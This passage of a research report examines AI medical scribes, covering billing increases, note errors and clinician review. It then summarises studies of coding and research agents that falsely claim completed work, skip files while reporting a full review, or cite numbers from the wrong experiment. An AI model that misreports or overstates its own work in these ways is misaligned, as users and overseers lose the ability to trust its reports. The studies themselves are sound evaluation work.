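These figures suggest that roughly half of the increase came from seeing more patients and the other half from higher billing per visit. The percentages imply a baseline of about 31 units and 29 visits a week, or 1.1 units per visit. At that rate, 0.80 extra visits would account for about 0.9 units of the increase. The split is approximate because the true number of extra visits could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.56 a week.

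Physicians chose whether and when to start using a scribe, and some may have done so just as they planned to expand their practice. Holmgren and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to know whether the extra units reflect more services, more accurate coding or upcoding (billing at a higher level than the service justifies).

Insurers did not deny a larger share of adopters' claims, which UCSF takes as a sign that the AI-generated notes met insurers' standards. This is weak evidence that the notes were accurate, because an insurer that checks whether a note supports the billing code has no independent account of the visit and will approve the claim if the note contains the right words.

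Other reported gains are larger. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider each month, about four times the UCSF figure. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) collects several more examples. Riverside Health in Virginia reported 11% more billed physician work and 14% more diagnoses of the kind that raise insurers' payments, and a Texas cancer practice found that documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. The Riverside figures come from the scribe's vendor, which has a reason to publicize its most successful customers.

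Additional diagnoses matter most in Medicare Advantage, where Medicare pays private insurers a fixed amount for each member they cover. The amount is higher for members with more recorded illness, so additional diagnoses raise the insurer's income even if the physician's fee stays the same. Insurers therefore have reason to welcome extra diagnoses here, but to dispute them when they pay hospitals and physicians for each service.

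### The dispute over hospital bills

Insurers make their strongest case with hospital admissions, which have a different payment system. Hospitals usually receive a set amount for each type of admission, and more if the patient has certain additional diagnoses. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, examined claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of admissions billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers chose the first group for its growth.

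They then looked at anemia from blood loss after childbirth, which can require a transfusion. They compared hospitals where this diagnosis had grown by more than 30% with the rest.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growth hospitals: anemia billed | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growth hospitals: transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia billed | 7.9% | 8.2% |
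| Other hospitals: transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues conclude that recorded severity rose without a matching rise in treatment. Transfusion is an imperfect test of the diagnosis, though, since even at the other hospitals no more than about one in seven patients with the diagnosis could have received one. The fast-growth hospitals also started at half the rate of the others, so part of their increase may be real cases they had been missing. That does not explain why they ended well above the rest.

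An audit at one hospital system provides a more direct test because it checked bills against clinical evidence instead of against other bills. The system's use of the diagnosis in maternity admissions had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. An insurer reviewed maternity charts with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% of the cases met established criteria for the condition. However, the hospital was an extreme case, and the insurer had a financial interest in the result.

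None of this shows that AI caused the rise. Wennberg and colleagues link the two because hospitals were adopting scribes and automated coding tools at the same time, but they did not compare hospitals that used these tools with hospitals that didn't. The same uncertainty applies to a later estimate of $942 million over two years, which the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association attributes to AI billing tools. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports the figure along with the vendors' reply that their tools correct years of incomplete documentation.

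Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for health care finance managers, similarly objects that the insurers confuse accurate documentation with aggressive coding. Hospitals also argue that their patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an aging population and the movement of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, and cites a rise of about 5% in the hospital case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. However, the index is an average based on the categories in which hospitals bill admissions. More intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker, so the rise doesn't show whether they are.

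Axios reports that insurers and providers in a Peterson institute working group accepted that coding intensity had increased, especially in 2025 as scribes spread. The two sides disagree more about the reason for the increase.

### Fuller records or unsupported text?

Some of the extra billing is probably for real work. In the visits that Weiner and colleagues secretly recorded, far more findings were missing from the notes than were invented. A scribe that captures more of the conversation could let physicians bill for decisions they had always made but seldom wrote down. Some clinicians quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* said scribes had not helped them see more patients, and many valued the tools for more complete notes and help with coding.

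Trilliant Health also considers fraud unlikely, because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among physicians at unrelated systems. But unsupported billing could spread without a conspiracy if many systems bought software that tended to include doubtful diagnoses and busy physicians signed the results. The 2013 HHS report listed a safeguard against this that outside experts had recommended. Record software would not prompt users to add documentation, but it could warn them when the documentation and the code did not match. Scribes that suggest additional diagnoses go against this advice. The warning is also less useful when one product writes the note and derives the code from it, because the two will nearly always match.

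Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota published a perspective on the unintended consequences of AI scribes in January 2026. In an interview with NIHCM, a health care research foundation, Neprash said that scribes might lower spending by reducing burnout and turnover among clinicians. But she thinks they may raise it, because so many of them include billing tools. Nong and Neprash are planning what the University of Minnesota School of Public Health calls the first nationwide study of scribes. According to NIHCM, it will measure the number of visits, the diagnoses recorded, the share of high-intensity visits and total spending. The study should show much better than existing ones how much scribes change billing, but not whether physicians did the work they billed for.

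Researchers cannot answer that question from claims data because both explanations produce the same claim. In the diabetes example, the physician may have discussed the patient's blood pressure, or the scribe may have copied it from an old note. Either way, the insurer receives a level 4 bill with two diagnoses, and the note supports it.

Reviewers could use a recording of the visit to tell the two apart. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, and reviewers could also check the billed code. They would first assign a billing level from the recording, without seeing the note or the bill. The invented figures below are for 100 visits at one clinic before it adopted a scribe and 100 similar visits afterward.

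| Visits | Before the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 work heard on the recording | 55 | 55 |
| Billed at level 4 and supported by the recording | 45 | 53 |
| Billed at level 4 but not supported | 0 | 4 |
| Total billed at level 4 | 45 | 57 |

The claims would show only that level 4 bills rose by 12. The recordings would show that eight of these were for work the clinic had previously underbilled and four were unjustified. An insurer would therefore underpay the clinic if it reversed all 12 and overpay it if it accepted them all. Some insurers already reduce bills without evidence like these recordings. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 Cigna began lowering many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Since scribes are good at producing documentation, this rule may mostly penalize physicians who write short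 notes.

The main practical obstacle is that the recordings may not exist. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a July briefing from the Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, warns that some scribes do not store recordings or transcripts. It also says that few independent studies have tested the tools' accuracy and that their overall effect on health spending is uncertain. Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy but removes the best evidence of what happened in the visit. To learn how much its physicians had been underbilling, the clinic would also have to record visits before it adopted the scribe, or at least some visits without one.

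A recording does not capture everything that counts toward the billing level. A physician may read test results before the patient arrives or spend 15 minutes afterward arranging care, so reviewers would also need the record system's event log. They would also have to interpret the conversation. A physician who knows that a scribe is listening may say "and your blood pressure is fine" mainly to get the condition into the note. The recording would then match the note and the bill, but reviewers would still have to decide whether the physician had managed the patient's blood pressure or only mentioned it.

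## What errors do AI scribes put into notes?

AI scribes leave out allergies, medications and diagnoses, invent details, and sometimes record examinations or tests that never took place. In an August 2026 audit of three commercial products, a strict review found at least one error in nearly a third of the notes. A review of a sample, using a looser standard for what counted as an error, found errors in almost every note. Health services rely on clinicians to correct the drafts before signing them. There is little direct evidence on how well they do this. In one trial of AI-drafted discharge documents, clinicians removed most of the unsupported additions but corrected only about a quarter of the wrongly expanded abbreviations.

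### From conversation to signed note

Dictation software turns a doctor's deliberate speech into text. An ambient scribe also has to interpret a conversation and decide which parts belong in the note. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, this extra step means it can omit details, attribute information to the wrong person or make something up.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scribe made by Suki, a California company. The software retrieves information about the patient and the visit from the health record and transcribes the conversation. A language model then summarizes this material as a structured note, which the clinician edits and signs.

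Some errors arise before transcription because the audio is incomplete or wrong. A scribe that works only from audio cannot record a rash that the physician sees but doesn't mention. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on staged visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. The first scribe carried 11 of them into its notes, and the second carried 12. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe repeated 8 and the second repeated all 10. Of the 10 in interpreting the clinician's words, they repeated 3 and 2, possibly because the scribes could also use what the clinician had originally said.

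Transcription errors can be easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into "plantenzorg" (plant care) and nebivolol, a blood pressure drug, into a report that the patient was having no fun. Drafting errors are harder to notice because the draft reads like an ordinary note. After a patient in the same clinic described a history of cancer, the cardiology draft included "Advice: continue chemotherapy".

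The draft then enters the record software that clinicians already use for templates and copying. In the Stanford system described in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, scribe text fills four sections that physicians can insert into their existing note templates. Another section contains a statement that the clinician reviewed the text. Like a supervisor's stock phrase, this statement can read the same whether or not the review was careful.

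### An audit of three products

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of scribe errors. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. Two of the scribes worked from the audio. The third, Scribe A, received transcripts and produced two versions of each note.

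The researchers used AI models to find the errors. Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, searched each note 12 times, 11 times for a specific type of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each of those 5,898 with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model settled disagreements.

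The reviewers upheld 618 findings in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%). Many findings describe the same mistakes, and the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. They graded 476 findings as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. The table shows some of the main groups.

| Type of failure | Findings | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy or medication information missing or wrong | 111 | 33 | Half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
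| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient named "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis stated aloud but missing | 53 | 22 | Advice for gastroenteritis without the diagnosis |
| History recorded as an examination in a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | A telephone call with examination findings |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing (ECG) that reception had yet to arrange |
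| Alternatives recorded as orders | 14 | 4 | Two prescriptions where the clinician had offered a choice of one |
| Abandoned treatment recorded as given | 11 | 1 | "Thumb spica applied" |

Several of these failures resemble the false entries that templates produce. During one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still contained a physical examination section that described the patient's rash. Two of the three products recorded patients' accounts as examination findings in this way. Fox and colleagues could not calculate how often this happened because they had no reliable count of the remote consultations in their collection.

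The last row of the table comes from a consultation in which a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, then immediately changed their mind, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two products recorded the splint as applied. The 11 findings amount to about two distinct errors in a single consultation, so they show only that a scribe can make this mistake.

Unlike a template, an AI scribe can write a false examination that fits the patient, with details such as the appearance of a rash. Such details used to be better evidence than stock phrases that someone had examined the patient, but they no longer show this when software can produce them from conversation alone.

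None of the products had access to a patient record, which probably made some errors more common than they would be in a clinic. Many real systems would supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding all invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. But a scribe connected to a record could make errors that this audit could not reveal, such as repeating an outdated entry from a problem list.

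The rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the British recordings and 13.5% for the small group of scenarios written without deliberate traps. The audit involved no real patients and had no human-written notes for comparison.

The authors work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI output, so they have a commercial interest in showing that such evaluation is needed. They used none of its products to measure the errors. They published their findings, instructions and code, but withheld the notes because of the scribe companies' terms.

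### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the samples also included 13 possible errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine. Either the AI reviewers were stricter than clinicians about what counts as an error, or clinicians tend to agree that something is an error whenever someone says it is.

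Fox and colleagues tested the effect of strictness. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. The model had originally been told to reject any possible error it could defensibly reject. This time it had to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

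| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The notes were identical in all four rows, so an auditor could accurately report that a quarter of them were faulty or that nearly all of them were, depending on the rules used. Even with the same strict instruction, one model found errors in twice as many notes as the other. Fox and colleagues do not consider either extreme the true rate, because no outside standard sets how serious a discrepancy must be to count as an error.

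The reviewer's instructions also affect comparisons between products. Under strict instructions, the reviewer upheld a share of possible errors about four and a half times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under lenient instructions, the share was only 1.2 times as high. The same product did best both times, but the other two changed places, so a hospital choosing between those two could pick a different one depending on the instructions.

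Strict reviewers are especially likely to reject possible omissions. A reviewer can check an invented fact by searching the transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The AI reviewers upheld 24.6% of possible fabrications and only 6.1% of possible omissions. Omissions therefore made up 23.1% of the findings in this audit, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers, so the lower share is not evidence that newer scribes omit less.

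The 31.3% figure for scribes also can't be compared directly with the figure for the human notes described earlier. Weiner and colleagues found at least one error in 90% of the notes from their secretly recorded visits, but the two studies counted different things under different rules, so the figures don't show that scribes are three times as reliable. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England does not provide a standard for calculating that rate.

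### Are AI notes worse than human ones?

Reddy, Gunnink and colleagues compared notes by AI scribes and clinicians for the Veterans Health Administration, the health system for US military veterans. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five simulated visits. To keep the comparison fair, the same 30 raters scored both kinds of note without knowing which was which. They scored ten areas, including accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness.

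The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was in a visit for back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the AI scribes' averaged 20.3. According to epocrates, that recording contained background noise. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the other recordings included accented speech and that the speakers in another wore masks.

Palm and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They took recordings of 97 real outpatient visits in five specialties and compared Suki's notes with notes by physicians who had listened to the same recordings. Reviewers found hallucinations, meaning content that the visit did not support, in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The physicians' notes were slightly more accurate and more concise, while the AI notes were more thorough and better organized. Average quality scores were almost equal,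 at 4.25 out of 5 for the physicians and 4.20 for the scribe. More reviewers preferred the AI note overall (47% against 39%).

The recordings may explain part of the disagreement. Palm and colleagues excluded those with very poor sound, whereas Reddy and colleagues deliberately included difficult ones. Reddy and colleagues also averaged 11 products, some of which may have been much worse than others. Palm and most of the other authors worked for Suki, which had an interest in a good result, although their study still found more hallucinations in the Suki product's notes. These notes date from October 2024, and scribes have changed since then.

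The scoring system is another weakness. Both studies used versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, which asks raters for their overall impression of qualities such as accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two ratings of the same emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. The finding that one group of notes was better is more credible than the exact difference in scores.

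Neither study compared AI scribes' notes with the notes that clinicians ordinarily sign. The human writers worked from a recording of a visit they had not attended, so they could not include what a clinician would have seen in the room. But they had no previous note to copy forward and no patients waiting. In the intensive care unit that Grattan and colleagues studied, residents' notes contained an average of three errors in the copied text alone. An AI draft could therefore be worse than a carefully written note but still better than a copied one.

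### Scribes in everyday use

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, ran a randomized trial of scribes at the University of California, Los Angeles. They assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, the physicians given a scribe used it in about a third of their visits.

Physicians assigned to Nabla spent 9.5% less time on each note, relative to the control group. The change with DAX was too small to distinguish from chance. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average note took 41 seconds less than before the trial in the Nabla group and 18 seconds less in the control group, so the scribe saved about 23 seconds per note. The saving may have been larger in visits where physicians used the scribe.

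The trial surveyed physicians about errors instead of counting them in the notes. Physicians said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", with average ratings of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns. The researchers recorded one mild adverse event, which suggests that obvious harm is not frequent. But a two-month trial is too short to reveal rare injuries, and physicians could only report the inaccuracies they noticed.

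A pilot study by Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, had the same limitation. In 2024, its 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 clinic notes and rated the quality of 356 of them. They found accidental omissions in 18% of those they rated. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of theirs, but the two groups used such different methods that the similarity may be a coincidence.

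In another randomized trial, by Afshar, Baumann and colleagues, average scores for note quality ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 across the areas assessed, according to Consultant360. Notes can average this high and still contain occasional serious errors, since one wrong dose may barely affect the rating of a clear and complete note.

Longer drafts are also harder to check. If clinicians spend less time on longer notes, as in the study that Wong summarized in November 2026, they have less time to check each line, although some of the time saved was presumably spent typing before. The extra text may also support higher bills.

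These studies do not settle whether scribes reduce copying. Fox et al., Reddy et al. and Palm et al. all tested single visits, with no earlier notes to copy. Lukac et al. measured the time physicians spent on notes, which could fall whether or not they copied less. A scribe drafts a new account of each visit, which removes one reason to start from an old note. But at Stanford, notes combine the scribe's text with text from other documentation tools, and a physician can still paste in last month's plan. Hospitals could measure the effect by using the record system's data on the source of each passage to compare the copied share of notes before and after clinicians adopt a scribe.

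### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Regulators in Great Britain do not treat a scribe as a medical device if it summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review. Fox and colleagues point out that this decision depends on the review. The review works only if the clinician reads the draft and can recognize its errors. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training doctors to use scribes, argues that published research has not established that either condition is met.

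A trial in a pediatric emergency department has since provided some direct evidence, although the software was not a scribe. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a preprint from October, describes how researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge documents that staff assembled from standard templates or that a language model drafted for a doctor to edit. The researchers analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

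| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Corrected before signing | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 82% |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 | 27% |

The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Doctors may notice an addition because they don't remember the fact it states. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to spot because it appears where they expect to see something and can look like a spelled-out version of what they wrote. The misread "PE" in Hirschtick's case survived for years in much the same way.

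Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that measured only how often they edited might conclude that the review was working. Neither group's final medical records contained a serious discrepancy, and families understood the documents equally well with both methods. The study took place at one hospital, and its detection rates may not apply to notes drafted from conversations.

The number of signed notes with errors depends heavily on how many errors clinicians catch. Suppose 313 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error, as in the audit by Fox and colleagues, and each has only one. If clinicians correct 82% of the errors, about 57 of the signed notes will be wrong. If they correct 27%, about 228 will be. These estimates are rough, and the true figure for scribes could lie outside this range, particularly for omissions, because a clinician has to remember what is missing.

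Evidence from older software is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those programs mostly misheard words, which often makes a sentence absurd, and omissions are harder to find, according to the review. It also reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, while physicians in the Nabla group spent an average of 3 minutes 49 seconds on each note. The cases were different, and many of the Nabla group's notes involved no scribe, but the comparison suggests that busy physicians may review drafts more quickly than clinicians in simulations do.

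Editing can also remove correct information. In a South Korean study that JUCM describes, six emergency physicians worked on discharge notes for 50 cases. The AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the physicians edited them and 4.23 afterward. The edited notes were still more complete than those the physicians wrote without AI, which scored 4.03.

Clinicians' reports suggest that they vary widely in how much of a scribe's text they correct. In a survey of British general practitioners, *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of the 141 who used scribes said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of the generated text, 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. The survey doesn't show whether doctors who make few corrections have good scribes or miss the errors.

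Patients sometimes find errors that clinicians have missed. In July 2026, Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 accounts from people who chose to write in. One of those people, a health care professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in their own summary and had it corrected. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another patient, whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told that they had the condition.

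Such accounts cannot show how often scribes make mistakes, and one patient told Healthwatch that a letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians. In its poll, 69% of adults said they would be more comfortable with scribes if health professionals clearly committed to checking the text. Patients cannot be relied on to catch errors that this check misses, because many do not know what the note should contain. An error that both doctor and patient overlook stays in the record, where later clinicians and AI systems may treat it as fact.

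## How accurate are AI agents' reports of their own work?

In a sample of real coding sessions, 37% of agents' work reports contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. Most of the false claims that users caught overstated what the agent had achieved, often after it had done some real work. In a separate test of long file reviews, agents skipped at least one file in about two-thirds of runs. In most of those runs, they claimed a full review or did not mention the skipped files.

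### Unfaithful claims in ordinary coding work

The 37% figure comes from Yang and colleagues, who drew their reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. They picked 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each session that had one. They then set aside reports that were outside the study's scope or hard to classify, which left 435.

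One researcher compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation, commands and outputs, and another verified the labels. They did not label a claim unfaithful merely because there was no test.

| Unfaithful claims in the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 273 | 62.8% |
| One | 62 | 14.3% |
| Two | 43 | 9.9% |
| Three or more | 57 | 13.1% |

Of the reports, 162 (37.24%) had at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those had more than one. The accuracy scores for FaithDetector, an automated checker that Yang and colleagues built, imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unfaithful, or about one in five. If every report had the average of about six claims and unfaithful ones occurred at random, nearly three-quarters of reports would contain at least one. The actual share was half that, partly because some reports are longer than others. Unfaithful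 claims therefore cluster in certain reports, so a reader who finds one has good reason to check the rest of that report.

The developers in SWE-chat work on public projects and chose to publish their logs, so the rate of unfaithful claims may differ inside companies. Yang and colleagues present the rate as a description of their sample. It could also be too low, because they counted a claim as unfaithful only when there was enough evidence in the records to judge it.

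### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues classified the errors using a different set of cases. They started with 1,221 problems that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had labeled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. The records were clear enough to classify 339 claims, some of which fell into more than one category.

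| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | "Done," after the agent sent the changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending tasks, when the directory listed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | One audio component blamed for silence, with no test that isolated it |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | A fix described as part of a proposed change that had been finalized an hour before the fix existed |

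Agents overstated success in several ways. In 110 claims, the agent called something complete or correct although a required part was missing. In 71, it promised that the code would work under conditions the code did not handle. In 56, it treated a limited step or check as proof that the whole thing worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would use it, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin froze the next time the user tried it.

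The 69.3% figure covers only false claims that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Users soon discover that a "fixed" program still crashes, but they may never check an explanation of why it crashed. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of the unfaithful claims in ordinary reports.

The "deployed and healthy" case described earlier, in which an agent reported a fix as live, is an example of misattributed evidence. The agent's records showed that the healthy result came from the older version of the code, so the agent could have noticed the mismatch without running another check. It left the version out of its report, so a developer who read only the report would have believed that the fix was already protecting users.

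### What happens after a user objects

After a user challenged an unfaithful claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.29 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These times exclude the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, when a developer may have been reading code or running tests. They include work the agent would have had to do anyway, such as sending the changes to the right place, so they measure the time spent on the whole problem and not just on the false claim.

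Tang and colleagues used an AI model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118. Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of these episodes, broke instructions in 38.33% and misread the developer's intentions in 26.95%.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints rather than of reports, so it leaves out false reports that developers believed. Yang and colleagues' sample is a better guide to how often reports are wrong, because they checked reports whether or not anyone had objected. The two studies are not independent, since SWE-chat supplied part of Tang and colleagues' data.

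Inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence that agents' reports became less accurate. The overall rate of episodes per user turn fell over the same period, and the share can rise even while the number of reporting problems falls. For example, if total episodes dropped from 100 to 50 and reporting problems from 20 to 12, the share would rise from 20% to 24%. The later months also contained more command-line sessions, and reporting problems were more common in command-line tools (26.66% of episodes) than in code editors (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two types of tool separately, neither increase was distinguishable from chance.

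### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) knew exactly what each agent had and had not read. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each task involved at least 100 files and asked the agent for a report that explained how it had scoped the review. Each of the eight proprietary models could handle the text of all the files at once. Nothing was broken or missing, so the agents could have finished the work.

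The researchers recorded every tool call and its output. They counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to that file appeared in the output, even as a search result. An AI judge then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files. It classified each incomplete review by whether the agent had falsely claimed to have read everything, not mentioned the gap, or admitted it.

Agents opened every file in only 32.1% of 1,140 runs. The last three columns below cover the remaining runs.

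| Model | Opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
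| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok-4.6 would look the most honest if an evaluator counted only false statements, but it usually did not mention the gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.

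In these results, an agent's claim of a full review was true at most 47% of the time. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409 others. If the agents in all 366 complete runs also claimed a full review, the claim would be true in 366 of 775 runs. A claim counts as true here if the agent saw at least one line of each file.

Skipped files also led to missed problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but their readers at least knew about the gap.

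In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate part of the work to helper agents and prohibited others from doing so. Delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the share of incomplete reviews in which the agent hid or failed to mention the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs because more agents finished the work.

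The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They did not test newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

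Some agents now run experiments and write research papers about them. For *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open scientific problems, nine agents wrote 135 papers, and an AI judge passed only 21 on research integrity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the agents had invented their results.

Members of the research team checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions against the agents' files. After they excluded settings and other values that were not results, 211 remained. They traced 158 of these to the right source. Another 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source in the files. Those six may not have been invented, because an agent could have calculated a value without saving it or quoted it from earlier research.

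| Number in the agent's paper | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Error of 0.045 for the new method | The spread (standard deviation) of results in a different test |
| Score of 0.9992 for the new method | The older method used for comparison |
| Multiplier of 1.57 for the size of a quantum circuit | A log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

The sample contained extra numbers that an automated checker had already approved, so 53 of 211 is not the rate of unsupported numbers in the papers. After the researchers corrected for this, real values from the wrong source still made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. That share comes from one benchmark and a small number of papers.

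This kind of error is more like copied text than invention. The woman's medical history in her husband's chart was also accurate information attached to the wrong subject. The error is hard to catch with a simple search because the number is in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that checking only whether a value appeared anywhere accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Their own program also compared the words around the number with the labels in the files. It accepted only seven of the 53, but confirmed only 78 of the 158 traceable numbers.

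### "All tests pass" and other attestations

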